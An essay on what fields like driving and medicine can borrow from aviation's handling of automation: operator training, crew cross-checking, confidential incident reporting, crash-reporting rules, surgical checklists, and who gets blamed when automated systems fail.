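Over decades, airlines have worked out remedies for the problems of automation, and other fields have begun to borrow them. One remedy is to teach people about the automation and about their own weaknesses in supervising it. In 2019 Stephen Casner and Edwin Hutchins argued that this training is a large part of why airliners now crash so rarely, and proposed giving it to drivers of partially automated cars.

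### A graph of airline crashes

The evidence is a graph of US airline crashes since 1960. Crashes fell steeply in the 1960s, when airlines adopted jet engines and radar, and then levelled off. In 1983 airlines began to fly aircraft whose autopilots could follow much of a planned route. By 1996 about half the fleet had such autopilots, but the crash rate was the same as in 1983. The rate settled at a lower level only in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

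Casner and Hutchins say that cockpits, regulations and the supply of pilots changed little in those later years. But they say airlines had started to teach pilots how the automation worked, how it affected their attention, and how to treat it as a useful but fallible member of the team. They infer that this teaching made flying safer and that automation alone had not.

The flat stretch of the graph is hard to interpret because automation may have prevented some crashes and caused others. Comparing different aircraft in the same years is more informative. According to figures from Airbus, each newer, more automated generation of airliner has had fewer fatal accidents per flight. Airbus has a commercial interest in these figures, and other improvements to the aircraft may also explain the decline. Still, the figures fit poorly with the idea that automation did little good until pilots were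 taught about it.

The later fall has several possible causes, and a graph can't separate them because they arrived within a few years of each other in the same country. Hart credits voluntary collaboration between airlines with cutting their fatality rate by 80 percent since the mid-1990s, which is largely the same improvement. But in 1996 airlines also began to install a better ground-proximity warning, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn the crew much earlier than the old system. The FAA issued a rule requiring it in 2000, so both the cockpit and the regulations changed.

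Researchers could learn more by comparing crews who had the training with crews who did not. In 2006 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed evaluations of crew resource management, the teamwork training through which airlines taught much of this material. Pilots generally liked the courses, and some evaluations found that they worked together better afterwards, but the reviewers could not establish whether the courses had made flying safer. Airliners crash so seldom that the effect of even a very good course would be hard to detect in the accident record. The training probably helped, but no one knows how much, so the graph is a weak reason to expect a large benefit for drivers.

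### What drivers would learn

Airlines first tried to educate pilots with longer manuals. The manual for a Boeing 727 had 342 pages in 1970, and the one for an Airbus A320 now has about 2,700. Casner and Hutchins think carmakers are still at this stage, adding pages to manuals that drivers leave in the glove box.

Part of their syllabus would teach drivers which features the car has, how each one switches on and off, and what can disable it. Mud from a puddle can block the radar, for example, and a mattress on the roof can block a camera. If the car ahead swerves around a stationary vehicle, the automation will probably not react in time. Drivers would also learn about themselves, including that their attention drops within about 15 to 20 minutes and that they overestimate how well they can take over.

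The rest of the training concerns how automation changes the driver's job. Casner and Hutchins want drivers to decide before a trip when they will use the automation. Drowsy drivers need more to do, but they may be tempted to switch on the automation, which leaves them with less. Drivers should also decide where to rest their feet, because people in one study moved them away from the brake and sometimes under it.

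Such a course would have a lot to correct. Casner and Hutchins cite a survey in which 11 percent of drivers said they would consider napping, reading or watching a film while a car's highway system was on. They also cite two experiments in which simple introductory advice changed how people perceived and used automation, though neither measured whether people crashed less.

Other evidence suggests that drivers forget the most important limitations. In 2015 Matthias Beggiato and colleagues reported on 15 people who drove a car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. The drivers quickly learned what the system did, but they tended to forget limitations that they had read about and never encountered. Such limitations can be deadly, because a driver may use a system for years before it fails to detect a stopped car. In the IIHS's 2019 test with a Mercedes dashboard, half the participants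 had a short lesson on the icons earlier the same day, and many of them were still confused.

Ordinary driver education has a poor record too. Katharine Ker and colleagues pooled 24 randomised trials of courses for people who already had a licence. Drivers who took a course had 2 percent fewer crashes, with a confidence interval from 4 percent fewer to 1 percent more. Casner and Hutchins know of similar results for teenagers, but reply that teenagers mostly crash because they drive aggressively or drunk, whereas automation creates a problem of understanding that lessons might solve. This is plausible for mode confusion but less so for complacency, and they concede that reminding drivers of the limits of their attention has not worked well in the past.

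Pilots are also tested regularly in simulators, and an airline can stop them flying if they fail. A driver who gets half an hour of training at a dealership isn't tested afterwards, and someone who borrows the car gets no training at all. Casner and Hutchins partly anticipate this problem by suggesting that the car could go on teaching the driver, as an experienced pilot does with a newer one. It might point out a cyclist who is hard to see, or advise switching off the automation near a dangerous junction. This seems more promising than a lesson because the reminder comes when the driver needs it, but nobody has shown that it prevents crashes.

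### A colleague who speaks up

When an airline crew cross-checks, one pilot changes a setting and says so, and the other confirms it on the display. If the aircraft strays from its intended speed or altitude, the monitoring pilot calls it out, and takes control if the other pilot doesn't respond.

A second person helps only if others listen to them. In 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other two crew members knew that fuel was running low but did not get the captain to understand how urgent it was. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Airlines developed crew resource management largely in response to accidents like this one, to teach captains to invite warnings and junior crew to give them plainly.

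Hospitals can copy this more easily than drivers can, since a nurse or a second doctor is often in the room. In a car, the nearest substitute is the camera that watches the driver's eyes. It does only part of a copilot's job, because it checks whether the driver is looking at the road but doesn't detect hazards there, such as a lorry parked across it.

### Learning from mistakes that hurt nobody

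On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The FAA responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report hazards and their own mistakes. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports, and it cannot punish anyone because it is not the regulator. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

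Aviation also separates investigators from regulators. Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States but only significant events on the roads, as the NTSB (2026) explained in a letter to Ford. Its investigators look for causes, and US law bars people from using their reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The NTSB can't compel anyone to act on its advice, though.

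Carmakers have less incentive than airlines to share what they learn about safety. Hart points out that airlines do not advertise themselves as the safest, because passengers who hear about a crash may stop flying with any airline. Carmakers do compete on safety, which encourages them to improve their cars and encourages buyers to care about safety, but also gives each company a reason to keep its lessons to itself.

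The table compares the aviation system with the main US rules for automated cars and for medical devices that contain AI.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Automated cars | Medical devices with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone involved, voluntarily | Companies that the regulator has named | Manufacturers and, for deaths and serious injuries, hospitals |
| What they report | Hazards and mistakes | Crashes with the automation on at some point in the last 30 seconds | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them |
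| Near misses | Yes | No | Only if a device malfunctioned |
| Usual deadline | Ten days, to qualify for protection | Five days for serious crashes, the middle of the next month for others | 30 days for manufacturers, ten working days for hospitals |

### Crash reports from automated cars

NHTSA set the reporting rules for cars in a 2021 order, which it loosened in 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the current rules. The order requires 106 named companies to report a crash within five days if anyone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For cars that do all the driving, they must also report any crash after which a vehicle had to be towed. These companies report many minor crashes too, but leave out most of those in which another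 vehicle hit theirs and did less than $1,000 of damage.

Several organisations asked NHTSA for more. It refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies, and said that verifying reports first would delay them. It also refused to collect the number of miles driven with the automation on, because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects and not to compare companies. These reasons are fair given that purpose, but without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate, and a company whose system people use constantly will look worse than one whose customers leave it off.

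The bigger weakness is that companies can only report crashes they know about. The NTSB found that Tesla had filed 2,439 reports on partial automation by the end of 2025, about 85 percent of the total. No other carmaker had filed more than 99, and nine had filed fewer than ten. Yet more than half of new cars from nine other large manufacturers could steer themselves within a lane by the 2023 model year. Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company. Ford's also send data, but the data don't include whether the airbags went off, which is partly why Ford learned of one of its fatal crashes from an owners' forum. Tesla may also have more crashes, but the reports don't show whether it does.

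NHTSA's own forecasts also suggest that companies don't hear about most crashes with partial automation. The agency expects about 3,700 reports a year on partial automation and about 2,800 five-day reports on cars that do all the driving, although millions of cars have partial automation and Waymo's whole fleet is under 5,000. City streets produce more collisions per mile than motorways, and the 2,800 figure includes test vehicles and crashes that only led to a tow. But these differences seem unlikely to fully explain why the two totals are so close.

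The categories have also been unreliable. NHTSA says companies sometimes reported a partial automation system as one that does all the driving, or the reverse, and that it is working with them to correct the errors. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticized the changes for doing little about underreporting.

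In 2026 the NTSB asked for a rule requiring new cars with partial automation to notify their manufacturer of a reportable crash. It had asked in 2017 for reports of miles driven with automation on, and has now closed that request as "unacceptable action". NHTSA plans to make its order a permanent regulation and could reconsider then. A confidential scheme for reporting near misses wouldn't have to wait for the regulation, since aviation's scheme is voluntary and separate from compulsory reporting. Test drivers and remote assistants would be obvious people to invite.

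### When nobody notices the failure

Medical AI is harder to monitor because its failures often look like ordinary medical mistakes. If a radiologist and an AI system both miss a tumour, the patient may learn of it a year later, and the hospital may never connect it with the software. In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues examined the US Food and Drug Administration's reports on devices with AI and judged the reporting system inadequate. Its forms, which suit a device that breaks, are a poor fit for software that works as designed but has become less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data.

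Developers of some clinical software have no duty to report failures to the FDA. US law does not treat a program as a medical device if it only supports a clinician's decision, lets the clinician review the basis for its advice, and meets certain other conditions. Hospitals can collect reports internally, but a pattern might be visible only in reports from many hospitals. The danger near Washington was similarly visible only to someone who knew what had happened to another airline.

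Incident reports are less useful in schools, because a pupil can slowly fail to learn to write without any single incident to report. They would still be useful when a chatbot gives a pupil dangerous advice.

### The surgical checklist

The surgical checklist is the best-studied safety practice that medicine has taken from aviation. It shows what can happen when a practice moves to another field, but it doesn't involve automation, so it can't show how doctors will work with AI.

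The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team stops to go through it before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm who the patient is and what operation they are having, check whether antibiotics are due, and count the sponges. Everyone also introduces themselves, on the theory that people who have already spoken are more likely to speak up later.

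Alex Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from the United States to Tanzania, and published the results in 2009. They compared 3,733 patients before the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and the rate of major complications from 11 to 7 percent. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist.

In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues reported on surgical checklists in Ontario, where the government had pressed every hospital to use one. They studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20 percent lower to 3 percent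 higher, so the checklist may have helped a little, but it did not come close to halving deaths.

One explanation is that the first study exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, the staff knew that researchers were watching, and other improvements may have happened at the same time. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, which left less room for improvement. Another explanation is that Ontario's hospitals did not really use the checklist. They reported almost perfect compliance, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is scrubbing in the next room. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, favoured this view and argued that teams need training and time to make the checklist work.

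A Norwegian trial gives Leape some support. Arvid Haugen and colleagues randomised the order in which surgical departments at two hospitals began using the checklist, after training the staff. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent, and deaths also fell, but not significantly overall. So a checklist can prevent harm when a hospital introduces it carefully.

The danger of this defence is that no result could count against the checklist if a success counts as evidence for it and every failure is put down to bad implementation. A health ministry that orders hundreds of hospitals to adopt a remedy will get the implementation those hospitals can manage. Ontario is probably the better guide to the effect of such an order.

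### Five proposals for medical AI

Ong and colleagues want medicine to borrow more from aviation, this time to deal with automation. The table lists their five proposals, each beside the closest existing practice in medicine.

| Proposal | Nearest existing practice in medicine |
|---|---|
| Measure how well clinicians perform without AI, and have them do some cases unaided | Regular tests for people who grade photographs in the British diabetic eye-screening programme |
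| Teach basic clinical skills before trainees may use AI | Traditional training, which was never designed with AI in mind |
| Set a minimum standard of knowledge about AI | Some organisations have begun to write standards, but these vary |
| Rehearse failures of AI in simulators | Drills for a dangerous complication of eye surgery, which hospitals run irregularly |
| Make sure clinicians understand what the system is doing and when to switch it off | Automated anaesthesia, where the anaesthetist has to know the system's limits and can switch to manual |

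Medicine has therefore tried versions of the first, fourth and fifth proposals, but mostly for other purposes. The eye-screening tests measure people whether or not they use AI, and the surgical drills do not involve it. Doctors have good precedents for each method, but little evidence that it would make them better at working with AI.

The fourth proposal would borrow the most from aviation. European rules require airline pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years. Ong and colleagues suggest exercises in which the AI is wrong, so that clinicians practise deciding when to overrule it and then discuss what they did. Where AI is routine, a hospital could also switch it off without warning to see how people cope. Airport security offers a precedent. Software at many checkpoints inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and the screener is told afterwards. Screeners therefore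 see weapons more often than they otherwise would. A hospital could add false AI advice to old scans, but it could hardly do so when treating current patients.

Earlier trials give less support to the third and fifth. The doctors in Pakistan followed bad advice despite their training in AI, and explanations did not stop a biased model from misleading hospital clinicians. Ong and colleagues recognise that a detailed explanation can create unjustified trust. They prefer the pilot's habit of switching to a lower level of automation when the current one stops making sense. That works in anaesthesia, but a program that reads a scan usually has no simpler setting, so the doctor's only fallback is to ignore it.

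They also suggest tracking how often clinicians agree with the AI, to detect overreliance. High agreement alone doesn't show overreliance, because two good readers will agree most of the time. A hospital would learn more from how often clinicians agreed with the AI in cases where it turned out to be wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

All these remedies require more of the person who works with the machine, and that person may also get the blame when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

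Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, because their instruments led them to believe it had too much water. No gauge showed the water level directly, and managers had tolerated a faulty part of the plant for weeks. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without it. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error rather than the designer's.

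US aviation regulations make the captain directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When a crash results from confusion between pilot and autopilot, as with Air France 447, the rules treat the autopilot as having worked and the pilot alone as having failed.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and public blame fell mainly on the software and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians had no way of knowing about the overdoses, and that the facts emerged slowly, after investigators had looked into the cause. An operator seems most at risk of blame when a crash is sudden and video shows them failing to prevent it.

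### Drivers in court

That describes what happened after the crash in Tempe. Elish recounts that within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the test driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. They charged the driver with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

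The driver was streaming a television show and so was partly at fault. Uber's own decisions had also contributed to the crash, but no one at the company faced a criminal charge. The case fits Elish's idea in how unevenly the courts divided the blame. In California, a driver whose Tesla had run a red light on Autopilot and killed two people also received probation in 2023.

Civil juries have begun to divide the blame differently. In two California trials in 2023, juries sided with Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a crash in Key Largo in which a driver using Autopilot had bent down for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The jury put 67 percent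 of the responsibility on the driver and 33 percent on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

Accident investigators also look beyond the driver's actions. After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB addressed its recommendations to Ford and the federal government.

### Doctors who follow or overrule AI

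Clinicians can be blamed for following an AI's advice when it is wrong, on the grounds that they should have known better. They can also be blamed for overruling it when it is right, because there is a written record of the correct answer they ignored.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a doctor's mistake is harder to defend in court when the AI got the answer right. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, participants read about an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. Fifty percent sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 73 percent when the AI had found it. Kevin Tobia and colleagues found in 2021 that people judged a doctor more favourably for accepting an AI's advice to give standard treatment than for rejecting it. Participants in both studies were members of the public who read short descriptions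 without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses, and real juries may think differently.

If doctors believe the results, though, they have a reason to go along with the AI when they are unsure. That would strengthen automation bias, and hospitals would lose some of the corrections they keep a human to make. Ong and colleagues call the clinician the "pilot-in-command" who stays accountable for the overall judgement, but they also cite work on AI ethics for the view that accountability can't rest with clinicians alone.

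How much blame a clinician deserves depends on what they could realistically have done. A radiologist who has time to read a scan before seeing the AI's assessment has real control over the result. A nurse who gets dozens of automated warnings per shift, most of them false, has much less, even if hospital policy gives both the final say.

### The case for holding people responsible

Many people would defend the captain's rule. A machine can't feel shame or go to prison, and if programmers, managers and regulators share responsibility, each may assume that someone else is checking. A driver who expects the carmaker to pay for any crash might also watch the road less. Elish accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable.

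Experiments give this view some support. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students work with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed bad advice less often. Being accountable for something else did not help. In an earlier experiment by Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling professional pilots they would be accountable made no difference, perhaps because they already felt responsible. But the pilots who said they felt more accountable checked the automation more.

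Holding people responsible can make them more careful, but only about things they can control, and it may add little for professionals who take their work seriously. It can also discourage people from reporting mistakes, an effect the students' experiment could not measure. A pilot who expects punishment for an honest mistake will keep quiet about it, and the next crew will not be warned of the danger. Aviation handles this by keeping the captain responsible while protecting people who promptly report unintentional errors. Hospitals could do the same for a doctor who reports having followed bad advice from an AI.

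A jury can hold both the operator and the manufacturer responsible, as the one in Miami did. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further for cars that meet its legal test of self-driving. While such a car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, and an authorised company is responsible instead. The person must still take over when the car properly signals them to. Drivers using partial automation don't get this immunity, because they are still legally responsible for watching the road.
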